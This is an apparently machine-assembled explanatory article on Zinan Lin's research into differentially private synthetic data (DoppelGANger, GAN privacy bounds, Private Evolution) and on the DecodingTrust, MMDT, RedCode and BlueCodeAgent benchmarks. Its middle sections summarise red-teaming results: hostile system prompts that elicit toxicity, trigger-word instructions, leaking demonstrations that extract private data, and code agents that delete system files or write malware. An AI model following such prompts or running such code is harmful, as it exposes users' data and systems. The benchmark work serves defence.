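# Zinan Lin's work on testing language models for trustworthiness and on private synthetic data

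## Zinan Lin's path to private synthetic data

Zinan Lin is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research who works on generative models (programs that learn from examples to produce similar ones) and their uses in privacy, security and networking. Lin earned a bachelor's degree in engineering from Tsinghua University in 2017 and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, advised by Giulia Fanti and Vyas Sekar. On the Microsoft staff page, Lin now gives the title Principal Researcher, though the header still lists Senior Researcher.

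The computer science bibliography dblp lists Lin's publications under *Zinan Lin 0001* to distinguish them from those of four other researchers with the same name. The later entries include two benchmarks that Lin co-authored, DecodingTrust for language models and RedCode for systems that write and run code. They also include Private Evolution, a method with Lin as first author that generates private synthetic data by calling an existing model. The method addresses a problem Lin had already encountered as a doctoral student.

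### Why artificial data can still leak

Suppose an internet provider wants an equipment vendor to tune its hardware to the provider's traffic. The vendor needs traffic records, but these reveal what customers do online and, in aggregate, how large the provider is and what it runs on, which competitors could use. Many companies in this position refuse to share their records. Some restrict access even within their own teams, as MIT Open Learning notes in *The real promise of synthetic data*.

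Synthetic data offers a way round the refusal. The provider trains a generative model on the real records and shares artificial records that show the same patterns, ideally without copying any customer's row. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that no row is copied. The model's parameters depend on the real records, and a model that fits them too closely can memorise a detail such as a social security number and later reproduce it in its output.

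A model can also leak private information without copying its training records. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to tell whether it was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model produces records unusually close to it. If the dataset covers only patients with one disease, correctly guessing that a record was included reveals that person's diagnosis.

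Differential privacy (DP) limits what any such attack can achieve. In the standard definition, which Steven Wu's lecture slides *Private Synthetic Data Generation* set out, a randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. Leaving δ aside, if an output has a 10% chance of appearing without Alice's record, it has at most about a 27% chance with her record included. Someone who starts out 50% sure that Alice is in the data can become at most 73% sure. Some information can still leak, but this limit holds for every attack, including future ones. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the inequality rules out very little.

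The δ term is roughly the probability that the promise may fail outright. For a dataset of m records, a useful δ must be far below 1/m. An algorithm that publishes one raw record at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/m, even though it completely exposes someone every time it runs.

Anything computed from a DP output stays DP, provided the computation does not use the private records again. This property, called post-processing, lets a DP model generate any number of synthetic records without weakening the privacy guarantee.

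The other is DP-SGD, the usual way to train such a model. Ordinary training takes a small batch of records, computes the parameter change that would reduce the model's error on each one, and moves the parameters in the direction of the average. DP-SGD first shortens any record's change that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how much a single record can affect the update. It then adds random noise, scaled to that length, before moving the parameters. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, and the final ε accounts for all of them. The noise also makes the model worse, sometimes much worse.

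### DoppelGANger

In *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2019) built a generator called DoppelGANger for data like the provider's. Each record in such data combines a time series with fixed attributes, which the paper calls metadata. For example, a record might pair a household's traffic over two weeks with the household's provider, connection type and state. The paper was a finalist for the best paper award at the 2020 Internet Measurement Conference.

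DoppelGANger is a generative adversarial network (GAN). One neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial records. A second, the discriminator, learns to tell artificial records from real ones, and the generator learns from the discriminator's errors and successes.

Generation has three stages. First, a small network turns random numbers into the attributes. A second network uses the attributes to produce two numbers that determine the maximum and minimum of the series. A recurrent network, which generates a series piece by piece and retains information about earlier pieces, then takes the attributes and the two numbers as input at every step and produces a series on a standard scale. Finally, the program rescales the series to match the maximum and minimum.

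The middle stage addresses mode collapse, the tendency of GANs to produce near-identical records from varied training data. Some Wikipedia pages consistently get more than 2,000 views a day and others fewer than 10, and a GAN trained on both on a common scale produced series of similar height and shape. Lin had earlier led work on PacGAN, a general remedy for mode collapse, but when the team tried it here, it did not fix the problem. The team got much more varied output by scaling each series separately and training the generator to produce the range as another attribute.

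Long series were also difficult to generate because recurrent networks lose older patterns as the number of steps grows. DoppelGANger reduces the number of steps by producing several time points in each one. With five time points per step, a setting that worked well on many datasets, a 550-day series takes 110 steps. The team also added a second discriminator that evaluates only the attributes, because the main one evaluated hundreds of values at once and gave the generator poor feedback on them.

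The tests used three public datasets: daily views of 100,000 Wikipedia pages over 550 days, traffic and packet loss in 600 American homes, and the resource use of 100,000 computing tasks on a Google cluster. The attribute for each Google task was how it ended. For the Wikipedia data, the team compared autocorrelation, a measure of how closely a series resembles itself a given number of days earlier. Real page views have weekly and yearly peaks, and DoppelGANger reproduced both without specific instructions to do so. The table gives each model's mean squared error against the real autocorrelation after training on 50,000 series.

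| Model | Autocorrelation error | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| DoppelGANger | 0.0009 | 17 |
| RCGAN | 0.0103 | 29 |
| Plain GAN | 0.0190 | 5 |
| Market Simulator | 0.0324 | 6 |
| Recurrent network | 0.1222 | 22 |
| TimeGAN | 0.2384 | 258 |
| Autoregressive model | 0.2777 | 93 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.6030 | 8 |

Even with only 500 training series, DoppelGANger's error was 0.0024, lower than every rival's. The comparison is slightly unfair to RCGAN and TimeGAN, the two rival GANs designed for time series. Their designers had tested them on series of a few dozen points, and the team took RCGAN's settings from such an experiment without retuning them for series of 550 points.

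DoppelGANger's lead varied on other measures. Its distribution of total traffic was slightly closer to the real data than the plain GAN's for cable customers (a distance of 0.74 against 0.87), and closer by a wider margin for DSL customers (0.68 against 1.14). The team also trained classifiers on synthetic Google tasks and tested how well they predicted the way real tasks had ended. A neural network trained on DoppelGANger's data was 43% more accurate than one trained on the next-best synthetic data, and reached 80% of the accuracy of one trained on real data.

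One of the team's tests gave a high score to poor synthetic data. The test measured whether prediction algorithms rank in the same order on synthetic data as on real data. The autoregressive model tied with DoppelGANger for first place, even though the autoregressive model's series varied so little that every algorithm scored about equally well on them.

### Testing its privacy

Lin and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing generated series with their nearest neighbours in the training data, and found clear differences. This is evidence against plain copying, but membership inference can succeed with much less than a copy, so they also ran a known membership inference attack against DoppelGANger on the Wikipedia data. The attack was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its success rate rose to 99.5% when they cut the training set to 200 series.

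Training the generative model on less data increased exposure, because a model with few examples fits each of them more closely. This matters because companies that release data often release only a small subset, believing that this reduces exposure. The 51% deserves less weight than the 99.5% because it is an average for one attack on one dataset. A better attack might do more damage, and a few unusual series could be easy to identify even if the average stays near one half.

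DP would replace such measurements with a guarantee, so the team also trained DoppelGANger with DP-SGD. The autocorrelations got steadily worse as ε fell towards 1, which the team considered a reasonable level of privacy, and worsened further with longer training. Lin and colleagues judged that existing DP methods destroyed fidelity "beyond recognition". Earlier papers had reported generating DP time series with little loss of quality, but they relied mainly on numerical scores such as the accuracy of a predictor, which can stay fairly good even when the data loses its time structure.

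Business secrets seemed easier to protect. A cloud company may want to hide its mix of hardware, which is recorded in the attributes. Because a separate network generates the attributes, the company can retrain that network alone to produce a false mix and leave the time series generator unchanged. But the model's relation between attributes and time series then stays the same too. If the company inflates the share of large jobs, a real cluster would at some point run out of memory, and a model that was not trained on that situation cannot reproduce it.

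Attackers can, in practice, infer secrets about a whole dataset. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) describes an attacker who estimates the gender balance of a GAN's training data by drawing samples from the GAN and running a gender classifier on them. DP does not protect such a secret, because noise that masks one record can leave an average almost unchanged. In *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) measure this separate risk as the chance that the strongest attacker guesses the secret to within a set tolerance. They reduce it by sorting the possible parameters of the data's distribution into bins, so that the release reveals the bin but not the exact value.

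### Does a GAN protect privacy by itself?

The membership results suggested that a GAN trained on plenty of data reveals little about which records it was trained on. Its samples might therefore already be differentially private without added noise, which would lower their quality. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2022), a revised version of a 2021 conference paper, proved that this is true in a weak sense.

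Their procedure draws training examples at random from a dataset of m records, trains an ordinary GAN on them and releases n generated samples. The proof needs three assumptions about the networks:

- A weighted sum of discriminators can express the log of the ratio between any two generators' probability densities. This holds for invertible generators with a discriminator two layers deeper.
- The discriminator's output stays within fixed limits, and the set of possible discriminators contains the negative of each of its members.
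- The discriminator's parameters are bounded, and a small change in them changes its output only slightly.

The argument then goes as follows. Swapping one record out of m shifts the training data by an amount proportional to 1/m, as the discriminators measure it. A well-trained GAN stays close to its data, so the two generators that result from the two datasets are also close to each other. The first assumption converts that closeness into a bound on how differently the two generators distribute their samples, and releasing n samples multiplies the bound by n. For any ε above zero, the samples are (ε, δ)-differentially private with δ on the order of

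(n/m) · 1/(ε(1 − e^(−ε))).

This form omits the errors from imperfect training and from a generator that cannot match the real distribution. The proof treats these errors as negligible, but nobody knows how large they are in practice.

More training records strengthen the guarantee and more generated samples weaken it. But the protection is only of the same order as that from releasing real data, since publishing n of the m raw records at random gives δ = n/m. At ε = 1 the second factor is about 1.6. If the remaining constants are 1, a synthetic dataset as large as the original gets a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Raising ε to bring δ down does not help, because ε would have to grow with the size of the dataset. A better proof probably would not help much either, because Lin and colleagues showed that for a single sample and an ε on the order of 1/m,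 δ cannot shrink faster than 1/m.

They also bounded the success of membership inference attacks, even when the attacker can draw unlimited samples. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The bound on the attacker's gain above 0.5 shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), where m is the number of training records, so halving it takes sixteen times as many records. DoppelGANger's results also showed attacks becoming less successful with more training data. The proof assumes a specific formula for how likely training is to arrive at each set of parameters, and they think this assumption is unlikely to hold strictly in practice.

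A GAN therefore needed added noise to provide a meaningful privacy guarantee, but the noise from DP-SGD had ruined DoppelGANger's output. Lin and colleagues saw a possible way around this. DP-SGD protects the model's parameters, but a company that publishes only samples needs to protect only the samples, which is a weaker requirement. Private Evolution, which Lin later developed at Microsoft, applies its guarantee to the samples and trains no model.

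## Testing language models and code agents: DecodingTrust and RedCode

Lin co-authored two benchmarks, DecodingTrust and RedCode, that test how language models behave when someone tries to misuse them. Other researchers led both. Lin is sixth of eight authors on RedCode and fifteenth of nineteen on DecodingTrust, but wrote Microsoft's October 2023 post about DecodingTrust with the paper's first author, Boxin Wang, and its last, Bo Li.

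### How DecodingTrust works

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI kept updating both, so the team used fixed versions, dated 1 March 2023 for GPT-3.5 and 14 March 2023 for GPT-4. They ran the tests through an inference API, which returns a model's outputs without showing its weights. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and the scores below apply only to the March 2023 versions.

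A chat model receives a system prompt, where the application's operator sets the model's role and rules, and then a user's message. The team tested models under ordinary conditions and under hostile ones, with prompts or examples designed to mislead them. The tests covered eight perspectives on trustworthiness, and the team later used them to score several open models, including Meta's small Llama 2 7B Chat. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

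| Perspective | What the team tested | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Does the model produce abusive language? | 47 | 41 | 80 |
| Stereotype bias | Does it agree with prejudiced statements? | 87 | 77 | 98 |
| Adversarial robustness | Is it accurate on text altered to cause errors? | 57 | 64 | 51 |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Can it handle unusual styles and events after its training? | 74 | 88 | 76 |
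| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Is it accurate after seeing misleading worked examples? | 81 | 78 | 56 |
| Privacy | Does it reveal personal details? | 70 | 66 | 97 |
| Machine ethics | Can it tell wrong actions from acceptable ones? | 86 | 77 | 41 |
| Fairness | Do its predictions differ between groups? | 78 | 64 | 100 |

### The toxicity test

The team took 1,200 toxic and 1,200 harmless text openings from the existing RealToxicityPrompts dataset and had each model continue every opening 25 times. Perspective API, an automatic detector of abusive language, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and continuations that scored at least 0.5 counted as toxic. The toxicity probability is the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation.

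| Model | Instructions | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | None | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Hostile | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | Hostile | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI had not trained GPT-3, an older model, to follow instructions or respect human preferences. The newer models did far better under ordinary instructions, so that training seems to have worked, but hostile instructions completely undid its effect. An article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gave 32% as the general rate under benign prompts, but that figure applies only to openings that were already toxic.

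A toxicity probability of 100% means that at least one of 25 outputs was toxic for every opening, not that every output was toxic. A model that wrote something toxic one time in ten, independently each time, would have a toxicity probability of 93%. Still, under hostile instructions, GPT-4's highest toxicity score on each harmless opening averaged 0.91.

The hostile instructions also explicitly asked for abusive language, so the test partly measures whether a model follows instructions. Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author, acknowledged in the Stanford article that doing what the user asks is nominally good. Following such instructions is more clearly a failure when they come from someone other than the user, such as an attacker who has tampered with an application's prompt.

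Wang and colleagues wrote 33 hostile system prompts and found that plain demands were more effective on average at eliciting toxic text than role play or disguised tasks. They also had GPT-4 write more offensive openings. Under ordinary instructions, these produced less toxicity than the originals, with GPT-4's rate falling from 31% to 19%. The team suspects that the model refused more of them. A more offensive prompt can therefore be an easier test, because the model recognises it as offensive.

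### What the models revealed

The team tested whether the GPT models had memorised private training data using emails from the Enron Corporation, a public collection of over 600,000 messages. OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, so the team assumed that it included these emails. They tested about 3,300 pairs of names and email addresses, leaving out Enron's own addresses because those follow a fixed pattern.

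When the team gave the models the 200 tokens (words or word fragments) that preceded an address in a real email, GPT-3.5 completed 5.2% of addresses correctly and GPT-4 completed 3.2%. When the team instead gave them a person's name and five other people's addresses at the same domain (the part after the @ sign), GPT-4 got up to 48% right and GPT-3.5 up to 44%. With examples from other domains, both stayed below 1%.

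Wang and colleagues took these results as signs of memorisation. The few per cent of addresses completed from context are better evidence for that than the 48%. Some of the 48% may be guesses, since anyone who knows the domain can build many addresses from the person's name.

Another test measured whether the models leak personal details that a user reveals during a conversation. The team told the model to protect personal information, put some into the chat and then asked for one person's details. They did this 100 times for each of 18 kinds of information, including phone numbers and passwords. GPT-4 protected every kind, while GPT-3.5 leaked several. But when the prompt included three examples of an assistant revealing such details, both models leaked all 18 kinds.

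The models were less consistent with secrets. The team told them about an event, such as a divorce, and asked if they could tell another person. GPT-4 leaked news it was told "confidentially" but not news it was told "in confidence", and it leaked more than GPT-3.5 overall. GPT-4 sometimes treated the question as a request and began writing the message. When the team asked instead whether telling the person would be appropriate, neither model leaked anything.

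### Why the better model often did worse

GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but worse under misleading instructions. On short moral scenarios without worked examples, GPT-4 judged 96.1% correctly and GPT-3.5 92.7%. Under hostile prompts, GPT-4 accepted immoral actions 54.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% for GPT-3.5. Both models rejected most prejudiced statements at first, but when a system prompt encouraged bias against a particular group, GPT-4's rate of agreement rose by 54 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 35.

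The team suggested that GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely than GPT-3.5, including harmful ones. This explanation fits one experiment especially well, in which the instructions told the model to give a specific wrong answer whenever a trigger word appeared. GPT-4 complied every time and stayed 95% accurate on normal inputs, while GPT-3.5 complied 35% of the time. The explanation would also account for why GPT-4 obeyed the order to protect personal details and then copied the examples that leaked them. The team could not examine either model's training, so this remains a hypothesis.

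In AIhub's *Interview with Bo Li* (2024), Li said more broadly that "GPT-4 is more vulnerable than GPT-3.5." The paper supports this only with qualifications, since GPT-4 was better at resisting altered text and at protecting personal details in conversation.

### Reception and criticism

DecodingTrust won one of the two outstanding paper awards for datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS (2023), a leading machine learning conference. The team reported in a Microsoft Research post that Lin co-wrote, *DecodingTrust* (2023), that it had worked with Microsoft's product groups to confirm that the vulnerabilities did not affect current customer-facing services. One reason it gave was that finished applications add protections around the model. The team had also shared the results with OpenAI, which noted the potential vulnerabilities in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's risks.

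The statement about Microsoft's services is plausible, because the benchmark tests a model on its own, not a finished product. But the statement comes from Microsoft itself and covers only its services at the time. Li argued in the Stanford article that a trusted third party should carry out such tests, "not only the company itself".

The benchmark's age is an obvious weakness. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) reviewed six years of papers from a workshop on trustworthy language processing. They still used DecodingTrust's distinctions to help sort the papers, but described such frameworks as snapshots of "a single point in time". They also noted that DecodingTrust doesn't test explainability, or whether people can find out why a model gave its answer. Truthfulness, the workshop's fastest-growing topic, is not among the eight perspectives either, though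 the questions about recent events touch on it.

Wang and colleagues had already warned that developers could train models on the published prompts and so pass the test without making them safer. They responded by generating new prompts automatically and keeping those private. They also released code that runs the whole evaluation on a new model with a single command. This keeps the list of evaluated models current, but a high score on the public prompts is still hard to interpret.

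The automatic scoring is also open to question. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that toxicity, bias and fairness are partly subjective, and left the comparison with human judgement to later work. In the test with secrets, a reply counted as a leak if it began with an affirmative phrase and contained no qualification such as "however". Also counting the qualified replies gave a much higher leak rate. Comparing two models under one rule is therefore more informative than either model's absolute rate.

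As a whole, these scores don't just track general capability. GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5 on six of the eight perspectives, and the much smaller Llama 2 beat both on four. Capability does affect the individual scores, but sometimes it lowers them. The robustness scores largely measure accuracy, which favours strong models. In the fairness test, a model predicts, for example, whether a person earns over $50,000, and the score is based on how often it predicts yes for different groups. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores a perfect 100. Four of the six small open models scored 100, and the team cautioned that a high fairness score can go with weaker prediction.

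### MMDT

Lin also co-wrote *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a 25-author successor to DecodingTrust for models that handle images. It tested foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Some turned text into images and others answered questions about images. The tests covered safety, hallucination (output that misrepresents the prompt or image), fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and distribution shift. No model led on all six.

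For safety, Xu and colleagues recorded both how often a model accepted a harmful request and how often its output was harmful. The two rates could move in opposite directions. When the team disguised harmful requests as innocent ones, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 accepted 88% of them, up from 62%, but the share of harmful images fell from 12.8% to 6.9%. Counting only refusals would have shown a decline in safety. Among models that answered questions about images, harmful output ranged from 1.4% for GPT-4V to 62% for LLaVA.

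The privacy test included 1,816 recent street photographs without landmarks. GPT-4o named the right country for 98% of them, the city for 60% and the postal code for 27%. The models almost never refused to guess the location.

The best model on hallucination, Amazon's Nova Pro, averaged only 47% accuracy. The team had selected the questions that three other models did worst on, so the low scores are a poor guide to everyday error rates. As in DecodingTrust, refusing often could make a model look fair. Llama 3.2 looked the fairest of the models that answered questions about images for this reason, but it did extremely badly when the team checked whether models kept to historical facts.

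### RedCode

A code agent is a language model system that writes code and runs it on a computer, so following a harmful instruction can lead it to delete a file, whereas a chatbot would only produce text. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for code agents, with one part on running risky code and another on writing malware.

The part on running code has 25 risk scenarios. Guo and colleagues took 12 from earlier safety benchmarks and distilled 13 from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. They wrote an example of each in Python, used language models to produce variants, and checked and repaired these by hand until they had 30 per scenario, or 750 in all. Twenty scenarios also worked in Bash, a language for controlling an operating system, which added 600 cases. Each of the 1,350 cases exists as code, a short English summary and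 a detailed English description, making 4,050 prompts.

Every test runs in a container, an isolated environment with the files, websites and processes that the test needs. A script then checks the outcome, such as whether a system file the agent was asked to delete still exists. Earlier benchmarks often used another language model to judge a record of the agent's actions, which Guo and colleagues considered unreliable.

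The script assigns one of three outcomes:

- **Rejection:** the agent refuses the request.
- **Execution failure:** the agent tries but doesn't achieve the risky effect.
- **Attack success:** the risky effect occurs.

The rejection rate and the attack success rate are both shares of all cases, but they need not add up to 100%. An agent can have a low attack success rate because it attempts risky tasks and fails at them, so the rejection rate is the better sign of caution. But because all 4,050 requests are risky, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

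The team tested 19 agents, which combined various language models with three agent frameworks: OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeAct and ReAct. Attack success was high overall. OpenCodeInterpreter was the safest framework, which the team attributed to disk protections written into its code. Within ReAct, stronger models such as GPT-4 generally refused more often. Safety reminders in the prompt helped somewhat, but attack success remained high.

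Agents refused risky actions on the operating system and files, such as deleting the list of user accounts, more often than they refused to run buggy code. Guo and colleagues saw the lower refusal rate for buggy code as a serious danger, because a bug such as weak encryption could later expose a user's passwords. That is true if the code goes into a real system, but programmers run flawed programs in test environments all the time, and doing so causes little harm by itself. The overall attack success rate is hard to interpret because it counts running buggy code as a successful attack, on a par with deleting system files.

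The wording of a request also mattered. In detailed tests, a GPT-4 agent refused requests in English less often than the same requests written as code, and the English versions succeeded more often. Detailed descriptions succeeded more often than summaries, probably because they told the agent how to proceed. The agent also refused Python more often than Bash. Some refusals seem to have depended on individual words. The GPT-4 agent was fairly cautious with web addresses that contained terms like "malicious", but agents refused less often when the team replaced the addresses with random characters.

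### Writing malware

The other part of RedCode has 160 prompts, 20 for each of eight categories of malware. Each prompt gives the outline of a function and a description of what it should do. GPT-4 graded whether the resulting code contained everything in the description, and the team ran the code through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. The table shows some of the results for models working alone and for models working as agents that could revise their code.

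| Model | Complete code, alone | Complete code, as agent | Refused, alone | Refused, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 67% | 14% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 33% | 88% | 31% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 49% | 79% | 11% | 1% |
| Claude Opus | 1% | 3% | 99% | 97% |

Every model scored higher as an agent, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the agents could see the GPT-4 grader's score and comments while they revised. Some of the gain may come from tailoring the programs to the grader. VirusTotal flagged at most 5.6% of any system's output, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the programs were still far less malicious than malware written by people.

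RedCode also found that models that were better at coding tended to write more complete malware. Scores on this test and a standard coding test had a correlation of 0.448, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Claude Opus was strong at coding but refused nearly every request, so a model can have the skill to write malware without being willing to do it.

### From attack to defence

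Lin and several of the same researchers later developed RedCodeAgent, which automates simulated attacks on code agents, according to Microsoft Research. *BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which lists Lin as fourth of six authors, then used automatically generated attacks for defence. For each new request or piece of code, the system finds the three most similar examples in a store of known risks, and a language model turns them into rules. A model then uses the rules to classify the new case as safe or unsafe. If it flags a possible vulnerability in code, the system also writes a test and runs it in a container before making the final decision.

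Unlike RedCode, the evaluation included safe cases, so a system that refused everything would not do well. Guo and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed threats and false alarms. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the system's average F1 across four tasks was 14.7% higher than when they asked GPT-4o alone for a verdict. The system scored at least 0.98 at spotting biased requests, malicious requests and hidden instructions. But the safe cases in those three tests were ordinary programming exercises, which may be easy to tell from attacks.

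Finding vulnerable code was much harder. F1 rose only from 0.64 to 0.68 with GPT-4o and from 0.75 to 0.77 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper reports that running tests cut false alarms by an average of 19.3%, but that was in a version without the rules, which make the model more likely to flag code as vulnerable. In the full system, false alarms on 140 safe pieces of code fell from 116 to 109 with GPT-4o and from 54 to 50 with Claude.

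## Private Evolution: making private images without training a model

Private Evolution (PE) came out in the same year as DecodingTrust. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023) asked whether they could make differentially private images using only a model's inference API. All five authors worked at Microsoft Research, and the paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024.

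The best methods at the time took a model trained on public images and trained it further on the private ones with DP-SGD. This DP fine-tuning requires a lot of engineering. With Opacus, a software library for DP training, programmers have to write extra code for new kinds of network layer, and layers that combine several records often don't work. DP fine-tuning is also impossible with a closed model such as DALL·E 2, because OpenAI doesn't release the weights. Some companies fine-tune their closed models for customers, but without DP, and the customer has to upload the private data. Lin and colleagues did not want to trust the API provider, so they required the queries to be DP as well.

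### How the algorithm works

PE borrows from evolutionary algorithms, which improve a set of candidates by repeatedly selecting the best and altering them. It needs a model that can generate random samples and make variations of a given sample. The steps are:

1. Ask the model for random samples. The prompt can include anything already public about the private data, such as that the images show dogs.
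2. For each private record, find the nearest generated sample and give that sample one vote.
3. Add random noise to every sample's vote count. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.
4. Set every count below a threshold H to zero.
5. Draw "parents" from the samples in proportion to the remaining counts. The same sample can be drawn more than once.
6. Ask the model for a variation of each parent. These variations are the samples for the next round, which starts at step 2.

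PE finds the nearest sample by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image so that similar images get similar lists. Comparing pixels directly would work poorly, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes a large share of them. Lin and colleagues mostly used a network called Inception, which produces 2,048 numbers per image.

Most samples may get few or no votes, and noise alone gives about half of the samples with no votes a positive count. Without a threshold, many parents would therefore be chosen by chance. A high threshold sped up the early rounds in the team's tests, but later it could remove useful samples from sparse regions of the data.

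Steps 2 and 6 are mismatched, since the votes go to the current samples but only their variations survive. Lin and colleagues address this with lookahead. Before the vote, the program requests k variations of each sample, averages their embeddings, and measures each private record's distance to that average. Results improved as k rose, but gained little beyond the team's setting of 8. With k = 8, each sample requires nine generated images per round, so a round of 50,000 samples requires 450,000 images and would cost $4,500 at one cent per image. The team didn't try to reduce the number of calls, and ran every experiment on locally hosted models.

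To see one round without lookahead, suppose each embedding is a single number. Five private records have embeddings 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, and the model has generated samples A, B and C. The threshold is 1.

| Sample | Position | Votes | Noise | Noisy count | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 50% |
| B | 7 | 2 | +0.4 | 2.4 | 50% |
| C | 20 | 0 | +0.7 | 0.7, set to 0 | 0% |

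The noise has erased A's lead over B, but the threshold has removed C. Suppose three draws give A, A and B, and the model returns variations at 1.2, 3.1 and 8.4. The average distance from a private record to its nearest sample then falls from 1 to 0.42. Some variations will be worse than the samples they came from, but these tend to get few votes in the next round.

If the records have labels, such as "cat" and "dog", PE runs separately for each class. Users who want more data can request variations of the final samples without further privacy loss.

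### The privacy cost

Adding or removing one private record changes one vote count by 1. This maximum change is the sensitivity of the counts, and the noise must be large enough to hide it.

Suppose someone sees the noisy counts from all T rounds. In each round, Alice's record raises one count by 1, and the program adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ. The best strategy is to average over the rounds, which leaves the shift at 1 but reduces the noise to σ/√T. T rounds therefore cost as much privacy as a single round with noise s = σ/√T. This remains true even though each round's samples depend on the previous round's counts. For a single round with noise s, the smallest possible δ at a given ε is

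δ = Φ(1/(2s) − εs) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2s) − εs),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x.

With σ = 8 and 16 rounds, s is 2. At ε = 2, the formula gives δ = 0.0000884 − 0.0000790 = 0.0000094, which is slightly below a target of 0.00001, so ε for that target is just under 2. With 64 rounds, s falls to 1 and ε rises to about 4.4.

The same noise satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ. At s = 2, for example, δ can be as low as one in a billion if ε is about 2.9. Unlike in the algorithm that publishes a raw record at random, δ here is not the chance of exposing a record outright.

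The figures depend on what it means for two datasets to differ in one record. Lin and colleagues define this as adding or removing a record. If it instead means replacing a record, the change can move a vote from one sample to another, which raises the sensitivity to √2. Under the replacement definition, 16 rounds with σ = 8 give an ε of 2.94 instead of 1.99.

Running PE on ten classes uses no more privacy budget than running it on one, because adding or removing a record changes the votes only in that record's class.

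The API provider doesn't learn more than this either. The private records and their votes stay on the data owner's computer. The provider receives the initial prompt and then the parents, which the program chose using only the noisy counts. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, the same ε and δ cover everything the provider sees in all rounds. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, also lists this as an advantage of PE. The guarantee doesn't cover the prompt, though, so a user who describes the private data there has to be sure the description is already public.

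### Results on ordinary photographs

Lin and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID uses Inception to turn every real and generated image into 2,048 numbers. It then compares the mean μ of each set and its covariance Σ, which records how the numbers vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

Lower is better, and a score of 0 means that the means and covariances match exactly.

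The first private dataset was CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. The team generated samples with a diffusion model, which makes images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Other researchers had trained the model on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. To make a variation, the program added noise to an image and had the model remove it. The program added less noise in later rounds, so the changes became smaller.

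PE reached an FID of 7.87 at ε = 0.67. Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, had fine-tuned a diffusion model with DP-SGD and needed ε = 32 to reach 7.9. The factor e^ε in the definition of DP is about 2 at ε = 0.67 and about 79 trillion at ε = 32, so at similar image quality, PE gave a meaningful privacy guarantee while the earlier method gave practically none. PE also took 37% as much computing time, not counting the original training of either model.

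The team then trained classifiers on 50,000 synthetic images and tested them on real ones. The table shows the accuracy after each of the first five rounds, with σ = 2√2 and δ = 0.00001.

| Rounds | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 72.46% |
| 2 | 1.99 | 78.78% |
| 3 | 2.50 | 80.83% |
| 4 | 2.94 | 81.15% |
| 5 | 3.34 | 81.74% |

The last figure was 6.1 percentage points better than DP fine-tuning, at a lower ε. With a million synthetic images and five classifiers working together, accuracy rose to 89.13%, but the lead over DP fine-tuning shrank as both methods generated more data. Someone who only needs a classifier can get higher accuracy without synthetic data. Training one directly on CIFAR10 with DP, after ordinary training on ImageNet, had already given 94.8% accuracy at ε = 1.

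CIFAR10 is also an easy case for PE. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, had pointed out that every CIFAR10 class has an identical class in ImageNet. A model trained on ImageNet has already learned from pictures of cats and aeroplanes, so success on CIFAR10 is weak evidence that PE would work on private data that is rare on the web. To test whether PE was merely picking out the right classes, Lin and colleagues compared real ImageNet photographs from the CIFAR10 classes with CIFAR10 itself, and got an FID of 12.21. PE achieved a better FID at an ε of only 0.38, so the votes must also have moved the images towards CIFAR10's style. The test does not address the concern about rare data.

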